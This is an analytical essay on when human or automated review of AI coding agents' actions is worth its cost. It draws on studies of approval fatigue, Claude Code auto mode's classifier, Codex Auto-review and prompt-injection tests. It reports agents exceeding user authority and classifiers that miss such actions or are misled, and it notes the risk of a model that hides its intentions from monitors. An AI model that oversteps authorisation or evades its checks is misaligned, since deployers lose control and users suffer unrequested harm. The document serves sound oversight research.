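The truck studies support the direction of the prediction for AI agents, but not its size. They measured which trucks had devices and who owned them, not how many harmful actions a check stopped. A trip recorder also costs the same however many decisions the driver makes, whereas a human reviewer costs more with every action. The largest difference is that the recorders worked by deterrence. A recorder could not stop a speeding truck, but employees drove better because they knew that the company would read the data and could hold them accountable. A deployer who reviews an agent's finished work can't count on that deterrent, so the harm that the review stops or undoes has to justify its cost.

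## What human approval catches

The design studio's break-even points were based on a reviewer catching half of all harmful actions. Real reviewers may catch far fewer, and their catch rate depends on what else they have to review. Someone who has just clicked through fifty harmless requests is less likely to catch a harmful one than they were an hour earlier. A deployer who sends a reviewer more actions therefore also changes how well that person reviews them.

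### One dangerous command in each session

The most direct measurement of what human approval catches comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent that runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt to ask for approval before it acts. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also tested its automated check on the same commands.

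| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check stopped 89%. Testers refused only 5% of the dangerous commands that the check allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. If a person had reviewed everything the check allowed, the number of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 937 to 943, or one more for every 175 dangerous commands.

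The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue. A $1 review is worthwhile when the expected loss is above about $6 at a 17% catch rate, but the loss has to be above $20 at 5%. The studio's payment, with an expected loss of $10, would be worth reviewing at the start of the session but not at the end.

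The experiment's design limits how far these numbers apply to ordinary work. The testers were in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have read less carefully than a developer guarding a real database. But they knew they were being evaluated (though not on what), and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have raised the catch rate above that of ordinary work. Part of the fall from 17% to 5% may also have occurred because testers who read slowly were less likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the product that did best in the comparison.

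In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but also points out that the check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Anthropic also studied sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the sample includes only flagged sessions. It still suggests that manual approval is unreliable even when users have real projects at stake.

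### Which questions people read

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. By itself, this is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. It is more informative alongside Anthropic's finding that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for upcoming work.

When users review a plan, they judge whether it matches what they want, which they know better than anyone, and rejecting a bad plan saves time later. When they review a permission prompt, they have to judge whether a line of code is safe to run. Doing that properly takes some expertise and perhaps a look at other files, and the command usually turns out to be fine. It makes sense that people read plans and click through permission prompts. But the 39% figure does not measure how often users catch dangerous actions, because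 many probably reject plans when they would prefer a different approach, and the experiment did not test whether they would notice a dangerous step inside a plan.

Users also bypass approval prompts when they decide the prompts aren't worth the interruption. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of those rules cover every command that starts Python or Node, two common programs for running scripts. A script can do almost anything the user's account can do, so a rule like that removes most of the supervision.

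Each of these users has applied something like the break-even rule, but with crude tools. Someone tired of approving harmless test scripts would ideally turn off review only for those, but the easiest setting to reach also turns off review of deletions.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval leads to accidents.

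A long run of approvals is also hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent. Ten approvals in a row may therefore be a poor reason for a tool to offer to stop asking.

### When harmful actions are rare

People catch a much larger share of threats when threats are more common. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed one threat in three, a far lower rate than Anthropic's testers. But players had been warned about threats, which made up about 34% of the commands they saw. Some also did well by denying many commands. About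 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect persisted when people were made to wait before answering and when they were shown which parts of the image they had not yet looked at.

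So the catch rate q probably falls along with the probability of harm p. If a better agent makes a tenth as many harmful mistakes and its reviewer catches half as large a share of them, review prevents a twentieth of the loss it used to prevent, while the reviewer's time costs the same.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

If each request uses up some attention, a deployer can make a system less safe by sending more actions to a person. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation to work out when this happens. After ℓ reviews, the simulated reviewer stops a dangerous action with probability

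r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s·max(0, ℓ − C))

Here C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before fatigue sets in. Each further review lowers reliability by s, which Turan sets at 0.02, down to a floor r_min of 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, but only one in five after 65 reviews.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 agent actions, 83 of which needed approval or blocking. A program scores each action for risk, sends those above a threshold to the reviewer, and lets the rest run. With a capacity of 25, the best threshold sends 64% of the actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous actions get through. If the program sends every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones get through.

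Extra reviews of harmless actions do harm because they make the reviewer less likely to stop a dangerous one that comes later. In this model, the reviewer always stops a dangerous action that arrives after 10 reviews, but the chance drops to 30% if 50 harmless requests also come before it. If all the actions were equally dangerous, sending one more for review would always help a little, because the reviewer's reliability never falls below 20%.

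The order of the reviews matters for the same reason. A reviewer who could check the riskiest actions first would lose nothing by leaving the harmless ones until last. Reviewers who approve actions in advance can rarely do this, because the agent is waiting for an answer, but those who inspect finished work can sort it by risk first.

Turan openly assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and no people took part. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), where Turan got the idea of a reviewer who tires, also simulates its human experts. Anthropic's testers did get worse as their load increased, but they started at 17%, not 100%, so a realistic curve would look quite different. The scoring program was also weak, and Turan chose many of the actions for their difficulty. The simulation is good evidence that reviewing everything can backfire, but the 64%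 figure shouldn't be used to choose settings.

Attention also may not depend on how many requests a person has already handled. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York who had received more than 1.2 million software reminders about recommended care. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But the number of patients and visits a clinician handled made no detectable difference, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

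Clinicians often have good reason to ignore a reminder, so how often they accept reminders doesn't measure how often they catch errors. The study compared clinicians with each other and did not change anyone's workload. Still, it suggests that uninformative requests arriving together do more harm than a long day. If the same is true for people reviewing agent actions, a deployer would gain more by removing repeated prompts than by capping the number a reviewer sees in a day.

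### Overriding the wrong recommendations

An attentive reviewer can still approve bad actions if they can't tell them from good ones or have little reason to object. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third decided alone. Another third had advice from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

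The warning made no detectable difference. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. They favoured women when deciding alone, showed no gender preference with the fair system, and discriminated against women with the discriminatory one.

Participants often overrode the software's advice. Even when a system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount advice from software, rather than automation bias, a tendency to accept it. But participants didn't override the discriminatory system more often than the fair one.

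If reviewers treated an agent's actions this way, their catch rate (q) would equal their false alarm rate (f). Under the break-even rule, such a review is never the best option, because whenever it is better than allowing every action unread, blocking every action unread is better still. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that supervision works, unless the reviewer refuses harmful actions more often than harmless ones.

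The participants' incentives may explain part of the result. Most would have earned more by following either system than they did by choosing for themselves, so the discriminatory advice was also profitable. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations need to monitor outcomes and set guidelines, because individual oversight alone does not prevent discrimination. This matters for the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

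### Whether fewer and better requests help

If reviewers are inattentive because deployers use them badly, fewer and better-designed approval requests might restore their attention. The evidence is stronger for improving the requests than for reducing their number.

In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. Cutting the number of prompts might raise the share a tired reviewer stops from 5% back to 17%, but the reviewer would still approve about five in six dangerous commands.

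*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a way to reduce the number of approval prompts. In it, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the task required, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked only about 40% of the seven.

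Most of the failures came from the prompts that remained. The group with rules chose "ask" 81% of the time, which postponed the decision, and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40.3% for people who reviewed everything. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan did not test that explanation. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to cause much fatigue, in which case showing fewer would restore little attention. Some of the excessive actions were also hardly dangerous, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed.

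Improving the approval request itself looks more promising. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks permission to send it to the auditor, and neither the recipient nor the file name looks wrong.

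The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. The first version, a plain prompt, gave a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

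| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and it is uncertain whether organising that information helped further. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the linked version than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the danger depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each version.

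The better screen also costs more to use. It takes 17 seconds longer than the plain prompt, which adds about 22 cents at the average labour cost of 78 cents a minute. It also led people to refuse about 6% more of the harmless requests, which adds another 9 cents if each of those takes two minutes to clear. The screen raises the catch rate by 31 percentage points, so it is worth using when the expected loss is above about $1. The studio should use it for the $10 payment but not for the 5-cent file edit. People almost certainly catch a smaller share of unsafe requests when those requests are rare, which would make the threshold higher in practice.

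A deployer could also protect reviewers from fatigue and loss of skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Reviewers tire within a session, they argue, and people who rely on agents gradually lose the skill to judge the work because they get less practice at it. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that tired people accept. The argument draws on decades of automation research, going back to Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators are less ready to take over from more capable machines. The paper reviews existing findings and does not measure how quickly people lose the skill of supervising agents.

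Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting people review related actions as a batch, enforcing breaks, rotating reviewers, and having them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also recommend that reviewers not be people who benefit when the agent's work is approved. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent requests authority to act. They partly accept that better tools will help, but doubt that any interface can help someone review well at the end of a long session. They also concede that users may dislike tools that slow them down.

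One of their proposals, planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them, has experimental support. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of images. When the researchers mixed 50 planted targets, with feedback, into 250 ordinary images, the students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms.

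Planted errors add to the reviewer's work, by a fifth if there are 50 extra images for every 250. When the students had to look for two different letters, the benefit also depended on how often the planted targets matched the real one, so a reviewer who practises on planted file deletions may get no better at noticing a leaked password. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection beyond what hospitals can already achieve by having two people read each scan.

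## Software as the first supervisor

In Anthropic's experiment, people stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and an automated check stopped 89%. The check also costs far less than a person's time, so a deployer has good reason to have software check actions first and to involve a person afterwards, if at all. The deployer then needs two thresholds of expected loss. Actions below the lower one go unchecked, software alone checks those between the two, and a person also checks those above the upper one.

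A cheap software check makes it worthwhile to supervise more actions, because some risks are too small to justify a minute of a person's time but large enough to justify a fraction of a cent. It also reduces the number of actions worth sending to a person, because it prevents most of the harm that human review is meant to prevent.

### How Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, software answers most of the permission prompts that users would otherwise answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the software examines and which it lets through.

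Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, always run. So do specific commands the user has chosen to allow. Many users had written much broader rules that let the agent run any script. Auto mode ignores those rules, because otherwise the most damaging commands would never reach the check.

Edits to files inside the project also run without a check. Anthropic reasons that version control keeps the old versions, so a person can inspect the changes later and undo them. If nobody inspects them, the edits are unsupervised, though usually still reversible.

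Everything else goes to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action before it runs. This includes most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside the project. The classifier uses a written policy with more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation or switching off logs. Deployers can add rules and list the services they trust. Under the policy, anything the agent chose itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a user who asks for a clean-up of old branches (parallel copies of the code) has not authorised a mass deletion on the shared server.

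The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results that the commands return. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. It withholds the results because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. Including both also made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions in Anthropic's tests. But without them, the classifier sometimes can't tell what a command refers to. If an agent cancels a job by its number, for example, the classifier can't see whose job it is.

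### Why the classifier has two stages

The classifier starts with a fast stage that gives a yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. An action that passes runs immediately. If the fast stage flags the action, a second stage reasons over the same information and makes the final decision.

Reasoning about every action would be wasteful, because reasoning takes time and uses many more tokens, and nearly all actions are harmless. The fast stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and only those go on to the reasoning stage. If reasoning used 20 times as much compute as a fast decision (an invented ratio), the two stages together would use an average of 2.7 times as much per harmless action, compared with 20 times for reasoning about everything. The real saving is probably larger, because the reasoning stage can reuse most of the computation from the fast one.

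Anthropic tested the stages on three sets of actions. One set, the "overeager" actions, contains real cases in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic actions) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

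The reasoning stage reviews only what the fast stage has flagged, so it can overturn a block but can't catch an action the fast stage let through. It therefore reduces false alarms but increases misses. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger correctly but had taken the user's words as permission for more than they covered. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

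The reasoning stage is worthwhile when an action's expected loss is low. If clearing a false alarm costs the design studio $1.56 in staff time, the stage saves about 12.6 cents an action by removing 8.1 false alarms per hundred harmless actions, but it lets through another 10.4% of the harmful ones. The two effects balance when the expected loss is about $1.20. The studio should therefore use both stages for its file edits, which have an expected loss of 5 cents. For the $10 payment, it should keep the fast stage's blocks and have someone clear the false alarms, provided that person can tell them from real ones. Auto mode applies the same two stages to every action the classifier checks.

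### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. A false alarm therefore usually makes the agent try again without taking any of the user's time. After 3 consecutive blocks or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and goes back to manual approval. If the agent is running where no user can answer, the session ends.

These limits make sense given the false alarm rate. At 0.4%, about 5,000 checked actions would produce 20 false alarms on average. If the errors were independent, three particular actions in a row would all be false alarms about once in 16 million times. The errors aren't independent, because a blocked agent often tries something similar. But a run of blocks is still good evidence that the agent has gone off course or that the check doesn't suit the work, and a person should look in either case.

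From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Anthropic also stopped charging those users for the tokens that the classifier uses for each check. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 made auto mode the starting mode on every plan. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

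Auto mode adds supervision to the quarter of Claude Code sessions that used to start with permission checks switched off, but it may reduce supervision for people who read every prompt carefully. In its description of the design, Anthropic calls the change "arguably a regression" for careful reviewers, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that serve real customers) themselves.

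### Deriving the two lines

The lower line follows from the ordinary break-even rule. If the automated check costs c_m and catches a share q_m of harmful actions, then without false alarms it pays when

p·L > c_m/q_m

A 5,000-token check costs about a third of a cent. The lower line is then at an expected loss of about 1 cent, given a catch rate of 89%, a false alarm rate of 0.4%, and a cost of $1.56 to clear each false alarm. Delay would raise the line, and is one reason auto mode leaves project edits unchecked.

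Without the automated check, a human review with cost c_h and catch rate q_h is worth its cost when the expected loss p·L exceeds c_h/q_h. If a review costs $0.50, or about 38 seconds of an average worker's time, and has the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, it breaks even at an expected loss of about $3.70.

If the check runs first, only a share 1−q_m of harmful actions is left for the person to catch. Let r be the share of those that the person catches. The review then prevents p·(1−q_m)·r·L of loss, so it pays when

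p·L > c_h/((1−q_m)·r)

The check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, so 1−q_m is 11%. Testers refused 6 of those 116, so r is about 5.2%. Their product is 0.57%, and dividing $0.50 by that gives an upper line of about $88.

| Action | Expected loss | Person only | Automated check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edit | $0.05 | Unsupervised | Check only |
| Payment | $10 | Person | Check only |
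| Deletion | $500 | Person | Check, then person |

The studio now supervises one more kind of action than before and sends one fewer to a person.

The line rises from $3.70 to $88 for two reasons. First, the check leaves less for the person to catch. That alone would raise the line to about $33, if testers had caught the check's misses as often as they caught dangerous commands in general. Second, testers caught the check's misses less often than that, which raises the line the rest of the way. The estimate of how often they caught them rests on only 6 refusals, so the $88 figure could reasonably be anywhere between about $40 and $240.

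The cost of the automated check, c_m, has no direct effect on the upper line because it does not appear in that line's formula. If token prices halve, only the lower line falls. The upper line rises when a deployer first adopts the check, and again whenever the check improves. For instance, a catch rate of 95% would put the upper line at about $193 if r stayed the same.

### When the upper line is too high

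The $88 figure assumes that the reviewer looks at every action the check allows and is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. If a more careful reviewer caught half of the check's misses at the same price, the upper line would fall to about $9, and the studio should send the $10 payment to that person for review after all.

The formula also fails if people review only the actions the check blocks. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. With a catch rate of 89% and a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the check blocks about 9 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Reviewing those 49 costs about $25, while reviewing all 10,000 costs $5,000. Nearly one in five blocked actions is dangerous, compared with one in a thousand overall, and people are much better at spotting dangers that turn up often.

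But a person who can overrule the check can also let dangerous commands through. The testers approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that the check blocked. If a deployer had shown them those commands as ordinary prompts and let their answers stand, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have fallen from 89% to 13%. Reviewers would presumably do better if they saw a warning and a reason, though the experiment didn't test that. As a precaution, Anthropic has a category of "hard denies" that the classifier should never approve, including sending code or secrets to outsiders. Organisations can add their own rules to it, and these hold even when a user asks for the action.

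The formula also doesn't apply when people review a plan instead of a command. Users push back on plans far more often than on commands, and the classifier can only estimate what they want from their messages. A single question about the plan can also prevent many bad actions, so the effort of a review is spread over the whole task.

### What happens in real use

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged real sessions, the automated check seems to have worked better than manual approval. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, and the rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

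However, these are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If Anthropic's safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have had the higher rate of serious harm overall. Anthropic has not published the flagging rate for each mode.

Users also choose their mode to suit the work. For the Anthropic article *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three companies that use auto mode. An engineer at the software company Gusto leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because they are used for work where serious harm is possible. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer, so each has more opportunities to go wrong. It's hard to say which effect is larger, so the comparison shows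 little about whether the check caused the difference.

Gusto also found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included at least one block. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. It may be, but false alarms alone could produce the same number. If the false alarm rate is 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the agent never attempts anything dangerous.

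The evidence for time savings looks stronger. Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. The people Vorwerck interviewed still review some actions themselves, and their choices fit the idea of an upper line. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads every review of a colleague's code before the agent sends it. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve Slack messages and emails. A bad message to a colleague may do only modest harm, but the sender can't take it back and can check it in seconds before it goes out.

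### Codex contains the agent first

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, draws its lower line differently. It runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Actions inside the sandbox need no approval. When Codex wants to act outside it, a feature called Auto-review sends the request to a separate AI agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that this changes the reviewer but not the sandbox's limits. The reviewing agent can approve low-risk actions and, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised.

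Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the rejections, and stopped and asked the user after the other 3. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. If each human decision costs $0.50, Auto-review would cut the cost of human review from $360 to $1.50.

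Under the break-even rule, a sandbox lowers L, and a classifier catches some of the bad outcomes counted in p. An agent without network access can't send a client's data anywhere, even if someone has misjudged its intentions, so it's reasonable to leave most actions inside the sandbox unchecked. But somebody has to set up and maintain the limits. Anthropic notes that every new capability needs configuring and that some work can't be done without access to the network or the host computer. Auto mode requires less of the user but relies more on the classifier.

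The companies' published catch rates come from different tests, though they look similar. Auto-review rejected 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions generated by OpenAI, while auto mode stopped 83% of 52 real ones from Anthropic. Trębacz and colleagues also report that, in three categories of attack, Auto-review rejected 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections (hostile text meant to take control of the agent). Across all categories it rejected 90.2%, though they considered many of the additional misses too minor to block.

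Anthropic commissioned a more direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, a testing company, using 720 prompt injection attempts. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. It is hard to tell from this how much auto mode's check helped, because an average of only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. When GPT-5.6 Sol had full access and no reviewer, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded, so Auto-review seems to have stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version.

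Trębacz and colleagues report that their testers misled Auto-review into approving some commands, and warn against relying on it to contain a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Both companies' catch rates look far too optimistic for one common kind of request, in which the goal is clear but the details are left open. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when similar jobs belong to other people. In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 such requests in simulated environments (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). An answer key listed which jobs, files, services and branches the agent was allowed to touch.

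The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the answer key. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81%). Of the 115, 51 were edits to project files, which auto mode does not send to the classifier. In these environments some project files recorded the state of live jobs and stored data, so editing them could do the same damage as running a command. A deployer with files like that should treat edits to them like commands. Among the actions the classifier did examine, it missed 70% of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

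Ji and colleagues caution that their 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, whereas Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. But many ordinary requests are vague. If the check catches only 19% of harmful actions on such requests, and a person catches 13.6% of the rest, the upper line is at about $4.50, barely higher than with no check. A deployer who had raised the line to $88 based on the tester experiment would be leaving a lot of harm to a check that misses most of it.

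Seven months later, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code, on Codex, and on Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's check missed 54% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, Codex's missed 93%, and Qwen Code's missed 80%. None of the checks blocked those actions significantly more often than permitted ones, so there is no good evidence that they could tell the two apart on these requests.

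The reason seems to be missing information. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers added a sentence to each request stating its limits, for example that the agent may delete only a particular person's development files for a particular component, and reran the checks on the same actions.

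| Product | Harmful actions missed | Missed with limits stated | Harmless actions blocked | Blocked with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(The Claude Code figures are noisy. The same 24 harmful actions, with the original requests, gave 13, 10 and 16 misses in three passes.)

Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. When Yang and colleagues repeated all the tasks with the extra sentence, none of the three agents attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs. The sentence both lowered p and raised q_m, and it covered the whole task, so writing one is probably a much better use of a person's time than approving commands one by one. But the researchers took the sentences from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users will forget some limits, and nobody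 has measured how often.

The two studies disagree about what the misses mean. Ji and colleagues describe their answer key as a mechanical application of the user's words. If Yang and colleagues are right, the key mostly depends on rules the user never stated, so even a classifier that interpreted the request perfectly would have failed. That would make the result less damning for the classifiers, but an agent that cancels someone's job does the same harm either way. A cautious check could also ask the user what they meant before allowing an irreversible action.

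Using a more capable model did not fix the problem. A stronger OpenAI model missed 82 of 84 harmful actions, while the default missed 77. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to cut Claude Code's misses from 10 to 1, but only because it refused to answer at the reasoning stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. The number of harmless actions blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. By contrast, Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models did better in OpenAI's tests. Perhaps capability helps much more when the danger is visible in the action itself than when the relevant rule is missing.

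### Models that make the same mistakes

A check built from an AI model may also share the blind spots of the agent it supervises. If an agent misclassifies a file as temporary and deletes it, a similar model may well make the same error and allow the deletion. The catch rate would then be lowest for the mistakes the agent is most likely to make.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. They found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. These results come from judging answers rather than approving an agent's actions, but the concern applies to current products. In the versions Yang and colleagues tested, Qwen Code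 used the same model as agent and checker, and Claude Code and Codex each used two models from the same company.

Both companies argue for separating the roles even when the models are related. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval as one more obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether to approve the action. Auto mode's classifier never reads the agent's justifications, so they can't influence its decision. These measures address motive and persuasion, but they don't help with an error that both models would make independently.

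A second check adds less when it misses many of the same harmful actions as the first. Two independent checks that each catch 89% of harmful actions would together miss about 1.2%, but if the second catches only a fifth of what the first missed, together they still miss 8.8%. Under the break-even rule, a second check that costs a third of a cent, with the same false alarm costs as before, is still worth adding when the expected loss is above about 44 cents. The studio should therefore run another automated check on its $10 payment before it pays $0.50 for an inattentive person. Ideally, the studio would choose a model from a different developer and test it on mistakes the studio's own agent has made, since a catch rate measured on planted commands could hide the overlap.

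### Rare and catastrophic harm

The mistakes discussed so far are common enough to count. The developers of the most capable models also use automated checks against a much rarer danger, that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, might cause a catastrophe. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors, which developers often build from their own models, as the main oversight of agents that developers run internally.

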